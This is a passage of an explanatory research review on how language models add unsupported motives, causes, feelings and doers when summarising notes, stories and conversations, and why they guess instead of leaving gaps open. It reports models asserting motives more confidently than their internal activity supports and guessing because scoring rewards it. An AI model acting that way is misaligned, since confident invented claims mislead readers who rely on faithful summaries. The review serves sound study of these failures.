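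People's beliefs about intent also influence how they describe an event. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to name a doer. A witness's choice of "the vase broke" may therefore be a clue to whether the witness thought it was intentional. If a model rewrites it as "Maria broke the vase", readers lose that clue and get a misleading one. The same kind of rewriting could have serious consequences in a police report on the use of force.

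### What models assume about motives

No one appears to have tried Rosset's sentences on language models, but Wu and Shi (2026) ran a related test on recent ones in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. In their story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and either stays silent or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. When the doctor reported it, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor's concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower.

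In a parallel story about an insurance employee called Stephan, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". Hostile motives, such as revenge, appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's explanations but in at most 1% of the model's. When Stephan kept quiet, the model named self-interest in every answer, while people named it in 81% of theirs. The model's guesses were more uniform than people's, as with ChatGPT's exaggerated pronoun biases.

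When one added sentence said that Stephan had a grudge against the colleagues, 55% to 93% of completions named a hostile motive. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead, 7% or less did. The grudge makes hostility more likely, but it doesn't mean that Stephan acted on it. If the notes on Maria's meeting mentioned an old quarrel with Daniel, a model might likewise treat the quarrel as the reason for her silence. This is a guess, because Wu and Shi's prompt required a motive and a summary does not.

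### Who did it, in model-written summaries

The closest direct evidence is in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), which compares news articles with summaries and stories that models wrote from them. Passives without a named doer, such as "the vase was broken", made up 11.6% of predicates in the articles, 9.6% in the summaries and 5.9% in the stories.

The models therefore used fewer agentless passives, but that doesn't show that they invented any doers. A model may have left the sentence out, or faithfully taken the doer's name from elsewhere in the article. In the study's more direct checks, no summary reversed the roles of the people involved, and distortions of who was accountable appeared mainly in the stories.

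That is weak evidence about intention, because a summary can name the right person and still turn an accident into a deliberate act. Nobody seems to have measured how often models change "did not answer" into "refused to answer".

### "Said", "claimed" and "admitted"

Verbs of speaking raise the same problem, because many imply more than that somebody spoke. If the notes read "Maria said that she left at 3:10", changing "said" to "claimed" adds doubt about whether she was telling the truth. "Insisted" suggests that somebody had challenged her, and "conceded" suggests that she gave way.

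Researchers have mostly studied a different error, in which a model drops the attribution altogether. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models that answer questions from a set of documents. In one case, a model stated a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. The models also made confident claims about speakers' intentions that had no basis in the documents. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* found that attribution was lost or blurred more often in summaries than in stories.

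Compression seems to be part of the cause. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) measured how often information about a claim's source and certainty survives when a model condenses its notes. It survived in 14% of cases when the notes were ordinary prose and in 30% when the notes had separate fields for that information. A second set of 60 claims gave almost the same result.

Even a neutral verb can affect how a model treats a claim. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models revised their probability estimates after reading new information. When the information began with "Someone said that", the estimates moved less, and more often in the opposite direction. One proposed explanation is that the models have learned a human habit of using "someone said" to hint at doubt. A model that reads "said" this way might also tend to write "claimed", but the experiment did not test that.

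### Inferring an intention and asserting it

Models may well become good at guessing what people intend. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, propose a task for measuring this ability, which they call attributional natural language inference. A model first chooses the intention $h^*$ that best explains what somebody did or said, and then draws a conclusion $C$ from that intention together with the observations $P$:

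$$P \cup \{h^*\} \vDash C$$

In the paper's example, a chief executive cancels a meeting to sign a takeover deal, and the press reports talks with another bidder. The model infers that the executive wants a bidding war and recommends a slightly better offer with a deadline. The advice may be sound, but the executive could also be waiting for further checks on the deal, so the observations do not entail the intention. The formal definition nevertheless gives the first step as $P \vDash h^*$, which means that they do. A summary that treats such an inference as entailed reports a motive that is plausible but absent from the source.

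Quan and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o, in a word game. Five of six players receive the same secret word and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one. The players describe their words, then vote on whom to eliminate. Spies won 9.6% of games when they reasoned only from the descriptions and 13.8% when they first guessed the players' roles. With a program that checks logical proofs, they won 17.1%. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a role in a word game is a crude stand-in for an intention.

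Players must also vote for somebody, however weak their evidence, so a high score would show that a model guesses well when it has to, but not that it refrains from guessing when the evidence is too weak.

Models may assert more than they have inferred. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity, which they read with linear probes. These are simple classifiers, trained here on texts that state a motive outright. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state concern for others and 0 is the level for texts that state self-interest. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the probe's reading for concern for others was 0.05, while the model's own rating was 0.79. The probe may have missed some of what the model represents, but the result is a reason not to take a confidently stated motive as a sign that the model found evidence for it.

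A summary can faithfully state an intention only when the source establishes it. If the notes record Maria telling Daniel, "I heard you, and I'm not going to answer," the summary can say that she "refused to answer." If they record only her silence, it can say only that she "did not answer," however good the model is at inferring people's intentions.

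## Which gaps do models fill most often?

The notes on Maria's meeting omit why she left, how she felt about the vote, how well she knows Daniel and what her job is. A model's summary could fill any of these gaps. Three studies from 2024 give the best evidence on which ones models tend to fill, because their annotators sorted errors by type. With stories, models most often misreported characters' actions or states, and less often causes or feelings. With everyday conversations, more than a third of the errors were guesses from indirect evidence, such as how two speakers are related. None of the three studies counted invented motives separately, and their figures can't be combined to rank the types of gap.

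### What readers infer without being asked

Psychologists have long argued about which gaps people fill as they read. *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (Graesser, Singer and Trabasso, 1994) proposed that readers try to build a coherent picture of the situation. Readers do this largely by asking why things happen, as Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019) explains. They therefore infer what led to an event (its causal antecedent) and what a person ultimately wanted to achieve (a superordinate goal).

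*Context-constraint effects on inferences for subordinate goal-action, superordinate goal, and causal antecedents* (Inohara, Horiuchi and Kusumi, 2008) illustrates the difference with questions. The answer to "Why did an accident happen?" is a causal antecedent, and the answer to "Why did he say that?" is a goal. The answer to "How did she earn so much money?" is a means, which explains less about why she acted. This theory predicts that readers will wonder why Maria left the meeting, but that hardly anyone will wonder which door she used.

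Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff disputed this in 1992 with their minimalist hypothesis. Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*, summarise it as the claim that readers automatically make only inferences that rest on quickly available information or that help neighbouring parts of a text fit together. Readers of "Daniel criticised her the next day" have to connect "her" with Maria, but they can follow the sentence without deciding why she left.

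Readers may not even work out whom a pronoun refers to. McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, describes experiments in which people read short texts one word at a time, at 250 milliseconds per word, close to normal reading speed. Each text introduced a man and a woman and later referred to one of them as "he" or "she". A name then appeared on the screen, and people said whether it had occurred in the text. The name of the person the pronoun referred to had no advantage over the other name, though it should have had one if readers had worked out whom the pronoun meant. The advantage appeared when the words came more slowly and the texts were short enough for people to predict the pronoun and the test.

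According to *Superordinate Goal Inferences*, earlier experiments by Long, Golding and their co-authors found that people also infer a character's goal spontaneously if there is a long delay between the sentence and the test. Another critique, *Minimalism versus constructionism*, calls the choice between the two theories a false dichotomy, because connecting two neighbouring sentences often requires a picture of the whole situation. For instance, to connect "Maria left the meeting at 3:10" with "The vote was held at 3:20", a reader has to know that people who leave a meeting usually can't vote in it.

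Much of this dispute concerns what happens in a reader's mind within a second or so, whereas a summary is a finished text. Still, it suggests that if models have picked up readers' habits from human writing, they should mostly add causes and goals to their summaries. The phrase "to avoid the vote" would fit either theory, since it names a goal and is also a readily available link between two neighbouring sentences.

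In five studies, Malle and Holbrook (2012) found that people observing someone recognised intentions and desires fastest, then beliefs, and then personality. If models follow the same order, their summaries should add "she wanted to avoid the vote" most often, "she thought she would lose" less often, and "she is timid" least often. But a person can infer a motive while reading and leave it out when writing, so a proper test would need summaries by people as well as by models.

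### Guesses about everyday conversations

The study of everyday chats by Ferracane and colleagues, where GPT-4 wrote of "their son Johnny", used one collection of short written chats made up by linguists and another of real spoken conversations. The researchers told GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, only to summarise each conversation. Two fact-checkers trained in linguistics then marked every passage that misrepresented the conversation or added something without evidence. They were told not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked passages into types.

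About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. Earlier research on news articles found errors in under 5% of summaries by GPT-3, an older model. A chat has more gaps to fill because friends leave out whatever they both know, while news articles usually explain things for strangers.

Roughly 38% of the two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with only 1% of the errors the researchers classified from BART, an older and much smaller model trained specifically to summarise. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the newer models' errors and more than half of BART's.

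These figures are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show that GPT-4 guessed 38 times as often as BART. If a model stops mixing up the order of events, every other type of error makes up a larger share. The marked passages in BART's summaries also came from older datasets, whose annotators followed different guidelines. Even so, differences in measurement alone can't easily explain a gap between 38% and 1%. The newer models' summaries were longer and less literal, which left more room for inference.

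The label for these guesses covers any addition that rests on indirect evidence, whatever type of gap it fills. The published examples fill in family relationships, but Maria's motive would also count, because the timing of her departure is indirect evidence for it. The 38% could therefore be mostly family relationships, mostly motives, or any mix of the two.

The study puts other types of gap under other labels. In one chat, Alyssa jokes that the best part of the singer Fergie's national anthem is that "she acts like she nailed it". In the summary, Alyssa likes the performance. This gets her feelings wrong, but the study classifies it as a misread figure of speech. When a speaker says only "Biden" and the summary gives the full name "Joe Biden", the study counts the addition as world knowledge. It counts mistakes about who said or did something as reference errors. These mistakes made up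 58% of the newer models' reference errors, compared with 5% of BART's.

Ferracane and colleagues think many circumstantial inferences are reasonable in casual conversation, but they are much less comfortable with a model inferring that a patient has diabetes because the patient discussed blood sugar.

### Novels

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024, because few people will read a whole novel just to check a summary. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each summarised 26 of these books. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged whether each was faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 78% of GPT-4's and 69% of those by Mixtral, an open model.

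The readers called 247 claims unfaithful. After setting aside 42 whose problem was unclear, the researchers sorted the other 205 by subject:

- 38.6% concerned a state, such as a character's traits, situation or relationships.
- 31.5% concerned an event.
- 11.2% concerned a cause or an effect.
- 11.2% concerned the book as a whole, such as its themes or narrative style.
- 7.5% concerned introspection, meaning what a character thought or felt.

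A claim could have more than one label, and the percentages appear to be shares of labels, because they add up to 100. The paper's appendix shows 36 labels for causes and effects and 26 for introspection. So at most 36 of the 205 claims (18%) were wrong about a cause or effect, and at most 26 (13%) were wrong about a thought or feeling.

In one summary, a man called Alan Bushy becomes a suspect because the murders were so meticulous, but in the book it is because he abused his ex-girlfriend. In another, a love story makes a character called Jade curious about a house, but in the book a dream does. Both are intrinsic errors because the model replaced a reason given in the book with a different one. A better example of an invented feeling is the claim that Juniper Song felt admiration when meeting Athena Liu. The reader objected that nothing in the book shows any admiration.

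Most of the 205 claims were like the one about Alan Bushy. The readers' explanations showed that about 80% contradicted the book, directly or indirectly, and 19.4% merely lacked support. (The paper's breakdown by model implies a slightly higher figure for lack of support, about 26%.)

That is partly because of how the study defined its labels. "Unfaithful" meant that a claim misrepresented the story. If a novel never revealed why a character left a meeting, a careful reader might well mark an invented motive as impossible to verify, or as "partly supported" if the departure itself was in the book. Kim and colleagues did not sort the claims in either of these groups by subject, although together they outnumbered the unfaithful claims. For GPT-4, readers judged 16% of claims partly supported and 1% impossible to verify, compared with under 5% unfaithful. A claim can be partly supported for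 reasons unrelated to motives, but the 11.2% for causes and effects mostly measures reasons that models got wrong, and probably misses many that they made up.

### Short stories judged by their authors

When a story leaves a character's motive unsaid, its author is the person most likely to know it. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 25 stories that nine writers had never published online, so that the models could not have seen the stories or any discussion of them. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work. Seven writers also highlighted individual errors and chose a label for each.

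| Error | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: what a character did | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 |
| Feeling: emotions, reactions and thoughts | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 |
| Character: who someone is | 2 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Causation: why something happened, or its result | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Setting: where and when | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| **All faithfulness errors** | 16 | 26 | 62 | 104 |
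| Unsupported interpretation, counted separately | 18 | 16 | 70 | 104 |

Feeling and causation are the two labels closest to invented reasons. Together they make up 7 of GPT-4's 16 faithfulness errors (44%), 17 of Claude 2.1's 26 (65%) and 14 of Llama 2's 62 (23%). Llama 2's share is the lowest because it made many more errors of other kinds, but it still made twice as many feeling and causation errors as GPT-4 and nearly as many as Claude 2.1.

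With counts this small, chance alone could produce some of these differences. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from 23% to 67% for GPT-4, from 46% to 81% for Claude 2.1 and from 14% to 34% for Llama 2. Claude 2.1's share was therefore almost certainly higher than Llama 2's, but GPT-4's interval overlaps both others. The true intervals should be wider, because the calculation treats every error as independent, and one mistake about a character may lead to several errors about that character's feelings.

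Llama 2 made 14 errors of feeling or causation, twice as many as GPT-4 made on the same stories. These were a low share of its total only because it made so many other errors. Llama 2 could not process a long story at once, so the researchers had it summarise the longer ones in pieces and then summarise the summaries. When it did this, it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two, which helps explain its 15 errors about who someone was.

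The labels are also rough. Three other researchers sorted a sample of 60 faithfulness errors and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.51. Some of the published examples could easily fit another category. In one story, the narrator dies on a mountain, which the text conveys with "The cold settled into me", but the summary says that the narrator decided to stay at the summit. The study counts this as an action error, although the summary adds a decision, as "refused to answer" does in the summary about Maria. Another error, which the study counts as a feeling, describes a character's relationship with their mother as difficult, when the two are close and the mother's cancer made things hard.

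Motives have no separate label, so a wrong answer to "why did she leave?" would probably be labeled as causation, and one to "what was she thinking?" as feeling. GPT-4 wrote that one narrator and his new girlfriend shared a desire for a simple life. The narrator had said only that she was "just like me", and readers have good reason to distrust him.

The count of 104 unsupported interpretations may be the most important number in the study, because the label covers conclusions that the story doesn't support or that make no sense with it. Subbiah and colleagues did not sort them by subject, and many were presumably about themes and symbols. But even if only a quarter were invented motives, that would be 26, more than the number of errors about feelings.

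An author judging a summary of their own story knows what a character wanted even if the story never reveals it. The author can therefore judge well whether a stated motive is right, but may be a poor judge of whether the text supports it. If the summary guesses a motive correctly, the author could accept it without noticing that the text never states or implies it.

### The three studies side by side

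The table below lists each study's labels next to the gap types from the start of this reference. The figures for conversations and short stories are shares of errors, and those for novels are shares of labels.

| Gap type | Everyday conversations | Novels | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | no label | 11.2% (includes effects) | 14% (includes effects) |
| Motive | no label | no label | no label |
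| Feeling | no label | 7.5% (includes thoughts) | 22% (includes thoughts) |
| Agency | no label | part of the 31.5% on events | part of the 38% on actions |
| Relationship | part of the 38% for circumstantial inference | part of the 38.6% on states | no label |
| Identity | part of "world knowledge" | part of the 38.6% on states | 17% |
| Background fact | part of "world knowledge" | part of the 11.2% on the book as a whole | 9% |

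Taken at face value, the table counts against the prediction that models mostly add causes and goals. Causes, effects, thoughts and feelings account for less than a fifth of the labels for novels and a little over a third of the errors in short stories. Mistakes about who did what, and about the state people were in, are more common in both. The second prediction, that desires rank ahead of beliefs and beliefs ahead of personality, cannot be checked because no study separates the three.

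### Why the table is not a ranking

The biggest problem is that a category's share of all errors doesn't measure how often that category leads to an error. Suppose that some summaries contain 1,000 statements about what people did, and 30 of them (3%) are wrong. Suppose also that the sources leave 100 motives unstated and the model fills in 20 of them (20%). Actions account for 60% of the errors and motives for 40%, so a table of shares would put actions first. Yet a missing motive was almost seven times as likely to lead to an error as a statement about an action.

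In general, if a gap type $g$ offers $n_g$ opportunities for error and the model gets a fraction $r_g$ of them wrong, its share of all errors is

$$s_g=\frac{n_g\,r_g}{\sum_h n_h\,r_h}$$

where the sum runs over all the types. The three studies report $s_g$. The question of which gaps models fill most readily is about $r_g$, and working that out requires $n_g$, which none of them counted. Stories are full of actions, and summaries of stories mostly consist of them, so it would be surprising if actions did not account for many of the errors.

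Opportunities for error are also harder to count for invented reasons than for other errors. Annotators can find statements about actions in the summary, but if the source doesn't say why someone left and the model adds no reason, nothing in the summary shows that it could have invented one. Annotators would first have to go through each source and list every action whose reason it leaves out. They would also need a rule for which actions to list, since readers rarely need a reason for details such as Maria's use of a particular door.

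Studies also define "causation" differently. The short-story study uses it for wrong causes and wrong results, while Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, use it for summaries that leave out an important part of the causal chain. They examined why annotators disagreed about 568 sentences from summaries of 32 amateur stories. Vague or misleading wording was the most common reason. The label closest to an invented reason was the least common of four. It covered summaries that spell out what the author left implicit, such as one that turns "strange figures" into aliens. But a separate label covered minor details that the summary assumed, so a small invented motive could have received either label.

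That study is also one of the few to compare models with people. Graduate students wrote 15 summaries of the same stories, and three annotators agreed unanimously on 76% of the claims in them, compared with 73% for the models' summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seem to make about as many debatable claims as models do when summarising fiction, although the comparison doesn't show whether they add the same things.

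Studies disagree even on whether models mostly add material (extrinsic errors) or mostly distort what is in the source. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which covers summaries of whole books, 95% of faithfulness errors were extrinsic. In the FABLES study, also on books, most of the unfaithful claims contradicted the text. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 statements that an automatic method had flagged as hallucinations in summaries by the more capable models. Only 17 were extrinsic errors, and 11 of those came from a single small model, OLMo 7B. These results could all be right for their own material and definitions. But invented reasons are mostly extrinsic, so they could account for far more of the errors in a study where 95% are extrinsic than in one where a much smaller share are.

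Overall error rates vary just as much. *SHAM-Bench* combines existing datasets in which people marked the hallucinated words. In summaries, the share of hallucinated words is 3% in one dataset, 15% in FaithBench and 47% in a third, which reuses older systems' summaries of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had studied. *SHAM-Bench* attributes these differences partly to the models and partly to the annotators' guidelines.

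### Newer models

All the models in the three main studies are at least two generations old, and nobody appears to have published a count of invented causes, motives and feelings in summaries by models from 2025 or 2026. Most newer studies lack the labels needed for such a count. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) had annotators check summaries of conversations between people and AI assistants for seven types of hallucination. These include wrong order, wrong speaker, wrong linking and material from outside the conversation, but none is specific to causes, motives or feelings. If a summary invented the claim that a user ended a chat out of frustration, an annotator might reasonably label it as outside material or wrong linking.

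*From Tokens to Semantics* is an exception because it has a label for invented causes, but GPT-4.1 assigns the labels rather than people. It judges each summary twice, and the summary counts as hallucinated if either judgment finds a problem. This catches more errors than a single judgment would, but probably also produces more false alarms.

*CineSubBench* (2026) tested how well models understand films from their subtitles alone. An automatic evaluator, working from reference texts, found an invented event in 71.1% of the models' synopses and a missing major event in 79.7%. Subtitles record mostly what people say, so a model has to guess much of what they do, which may explain these errors. The choice of source therefore affects which gaps a study finds. Meeting minutes, for example, list actions and leave out most of the talk, so a model would have to guess much of what people said.

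The evaluator also had a label for leaving out a character's motivation, which it applied to 24.6% of the outputs in one task. So a model that adds motives the source lacks may also drop motives the source gives.

The most direct evidence on recent models and motives comes from *MultivationBench*, a multiple-choice test by Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models 1,000 stories told in pictures and captions, and asked what motivated the characters at 4,023 points. In one story, Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone. Her most likely motive at that moment is curiosity, but two pictures later the phone shows a family photograph, and loneliness becomes the better explanation. More than one motive could be correct, and the models could select any number.

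Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from 2025, ticked an unsupported motive almost three times as often as they missed a valid one. Nemotron Nano, a smaller model from Nvidia, ticked over 31,000 unsupported motives and missed about 7,000 valid ones. The researchers call this over-interpretation. Subtracting the missed motives from the unsupported ones shows how many more motives a model ticked than the human annotators did. For Nemotron Nano, the difference is about 24,000 across 16,092 questions, or roughly one and a half extra motives per question.

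People did much better on the same test. On the questions with the finest distinctions between motives, they picked exactly the right set 64% of the time, compared with 31% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash. Across all the questions, the models did best on motives visible in a single scene, such as hunger, safety or romance, and worst on those that require knowing the character for longer, such as status and independence. A motive like "to avoid the vote", which rests on two neighbouring facts, resembles the easier kind, so a model would probably find it without trouble.

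Chung and colleagues used Gemini and Grok models to help build the test, which may have affected those models' scores. A more serious limitation for this report is that each question has at least one correct motive. A model that selects too many motives on such a test may also add too many to a summary, but it never had the option of answering that the story gives no motive.

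## Why do models fill a gap instead of leaving it open?

A model summarising Maria's meeting can leave out her motive, unlike a model taking a multiple-choice test on motives, which has to choose an answer. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models fill such gaps anyway. General knowledge may override the source, models may learn the habit from example summaries, scoring may reward guesses, and some kinds of text may require details that nobody has supplied. Some of the experiments changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, while others only found a correlation. Hardly any looked specifically at invented reasons.

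### Knowledge that competes with the source

A model writes every summary using what it learned in training about which words tend to go together. Researchers call this the language prior. It supplies correct grammar, but also the typical reason for an action, such as leaving a meeting early. It presumably also includes the expectation that a reason will follow verbs like "criticise".

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, drew this as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four arrows:

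- events → source
- language prior → source
- source → summary
- language prior → summary

The prior affects the source because whoever wrote the source also relied on habits of language. The problem comes from the prior's direct effect on the summary, which can add words that have no basis in the source. For example, a model that has often seen the phrase "green leaves" may write it when summarizing a source about red maple leaves.

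Nobody can switch off a model's prior to see what the source contributes alone, but it is easy to take away the source. Let $Y(S,K)$ be the model's output given source $S$ and prior $K$, and let $\varnothing$ mark whatever is missing. The total effect of both, and the effect of the prior alone, are

$$E_{\text{total}}=Y(S,K)-Y(\varnothing,\varnothing),\qquad E_{K}=Y(\varnothing,K)-Y(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

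Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effect of the source:

$$E_{S}=E_{\text{total}}-E_{K}=Y(S,K)-Y(\varnothing,K)$$

The output with neither source nor prior, which nobody could measure, cancels out.

In practice, a completely empty source confuses a summarisation model so much that it gives almost every word a probability near zero. Xie and colleagues therefore hide only the passages relevant to the word they are testing. If $S'$ is the source with those passages hidden, the score of a word $w_t$ is

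$$P(w_t\mid S,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})-P(w_t\mid S',w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

and the score of a summary is the average over its important words, such as nouns and verbs. One article reported that Tiger Woods had practised at Augusta on Monday, and the summary began "The American". "Monday" scored 0.63 and "Augusta" 0.41, but "American" scored only 0.03, because the article never mentioned Woods's nationality.

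A low score is ambiguous, though, because the model may find "American" likely with or without the passage, which would point to the prior, or unlikely in both cases. On one set of news summaries, the scores correlated with human judgements of consistency at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier measure. On another set, the correlation was only 0.24.

When applied to Maria's motive, the method has the same weakness as the test by Cao and colleagues. The vote is in the source, so the word "vote" would score high, and the average could easily hide the unsupported part, "to avoid".

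### Taking the prior out while the model writes

A stronger test is to weaken the prior and see whether the summaries improve. Dong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries*, did this by applying the subtraction at every step of writing. In simplified form, the model chooses its next word by the adjusted score

$$P(w_t\mid S,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})-\alpha\,P(w_t\mid S',w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

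where $\alpha$ sets how much of the prior to remove. Suppose that after "Maria left", a model gives "to" a probability of 0.40 and a full stop 0.35. With the relevant passages hidden, it gives them 0.30 and 0.10. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, "to" drops to 0.25 and the full stop to 0.30, so the sentence ends before it reaches a motive. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers compared their system with PEGASUS, a summarisation model from 2020, on two collections of news articles. Their system did better on nine of ten automatic consistency scores, by around five points at most, and about one point worse on the tenth. Its summaries also overlapped slightly less with the ones journalists had written.

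This evidence comes from an intervention, but the system changed more than the prior. It also reduced the influence of irrelevant passages in the source. For example, an article about a cricket team that scored no runs quoted a player who said that "all they needed to do was hit a wall to get one run", and in a faulty summary, a boy hit one run. A separate component estimated how inconsistent the text was becoming and adjusted the correction to match. The experiment therefore supports the causal graph as a whole better than it supports any single causal link in it.

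### A good explanation is not always a likely one

Inferring a cause from its effects is called abduction. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn might conclude that it rained, although a sprinkler would explain the lawn just as well. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce text that looks like abduction because human writing is full of it. Models learn, for instance, that "because" often introduces an explanation. In this view, models generate candidate explanations without testing them. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and other researchers think models do reason to some extent.

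Even sound reasoning has to weigh how well an explanation fits against how common it is. Bayes' theorem, which Floridi and colleagues use to make abduction precise, states that the probability of a motive $m$ given the evidence $e$ is proportional to the product of the two:

$$P(m\mid e)\propto P(e\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose that 2% of people who leave meetings early do it to dodge a vote, and that all of them leave in the last ten minutes before it. Suppose also that 10% of the others happen to leave in those ten minutes. The probability that somebody who leaves then is dodging the vote is

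$$\frac{0.02\times 1}{0.02\times 1+0.98\times 0.10}\approx 17\%$$

If someone leaves just before a vote, a wish to avoid voting would explain the timing perfectly, but that explanation is still probably wrong. A model may be especially prone to assuming this motive because it learns from what people write, and a person who leaves to dodge a vote is more likely to end up in a news story than one who leaves to catch a train.

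### Example summaries that go beyond their articles

The language prior comes from all of a model's training text, but the much smaller set of examples that teach a model to summarise may also lead it to fill gaps. The best-studied set, XSum, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote for the article. The rest of the article need not repeat what that sentence says, so once the two are separated, some facts in the summary have no support in the remaining text.

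As well as summaries by four systems, Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the journalists' sentences for the same 500 articles.

| Who wrote the summaries | Any unsupported content | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Four systems trained on XSum | 73.1–79.3% | 63.3–71.5% | 16.9–19.9% |

The systems added outside material nearly as often as the journalists did, which is consistent with their having learned the habit from the journalists. The journalists knew the stories, so their additions were presumably true, but the systems learned to add things without the knowledge to get them right. If an article's opening sentence says that a minister resigned over a scandal and the rest takes that for granted, a model trained to produce the opening from the rest learns that a summary may give a reason the article lacks.

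The examples can't be the whole explanation, because the systems distorted the article's own content more than twice as often as the journalists did. Two of the systems had the same basic design and examples, but one started from a model already trained on general text. Its summaries were fully faithful 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the other. General knowledge made summaries more faithful in this case, which complicates the idea that the prior simply competes with the source. Maynez and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes a model more confident about using words from the document.

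The evidence that the training examples cause these additions is correlational, because the study didn't train the same system on a cleaned-up XSum to see whether the additions disappeared. PEGASUS offers a rough comparison. On one measure used by Dong and colleagues, based on whether questions about a summary get the same answers from the article, PEGASUS scored 76 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail but only 21 on XSum. That difference fits the theory, but XSum summaries are also much shorter and reword the article more, which could lower the score.

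Developers of today's chat models mostly don't publish the examples they train on, so outsiders can't tell how many contain invented reasons.

### Marks for guessing

A student loses nothing by guessing on an exam question if a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models are in the same position. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

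Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model which generates text will make errors at a rate tied to how badly it would do at telling valid statements from errors:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the training text. Both correction terms are small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

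A person's motive on a particular afternoon, like a birthday, can't be learned from other texts. But a summary can leave the motive out, whereas somebody who asks for a birthday wants a date. The proof therefore suggests only a risk that a model will invent a motive. The risk arises because pretraining pushes a model to give reasons about as often as they appear in its training text. If people usually explain why somebody left a meeting, the model will tend to explain it too, even when it can't know why.

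The second part concerns the later stages of training, which could correct the habit. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so under ordinary marking a guess always pays. If each error costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p-L(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Few tests have such a penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

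They also ran an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. This check reduced errors but also correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the instructions included a one-point penalty for each error, the same check improved every model's score.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score when errors cost a point | The same, with the check |
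|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models also declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, so instructions can reduce some of the guessing. The models still guessed too much, since with penalties of three or nine points and no check, all four would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment shows that ordinary marking favours a model that guesses, but not that such marking made these models guess, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different marking schemes.

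### Does scoring have the same effect on summaries?

A factual question has a correct answer that the model may not know. But if the notes don't explain why Maria left, "the notes give no reason" is correct, and anyone who checks it against the notes should give it full marks. The argument about guessing therefore applies to summaries only if the people or models that rate them prefer fuller ones and don't check them carefully.

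Suppose that a plausible reason makes a summary more appealing by $b$ points, that a rater who notices it is invented deducts $c$ points, and that raters notice with probability $q$. Inventing a reason then pays when

$$b>q\,c$$

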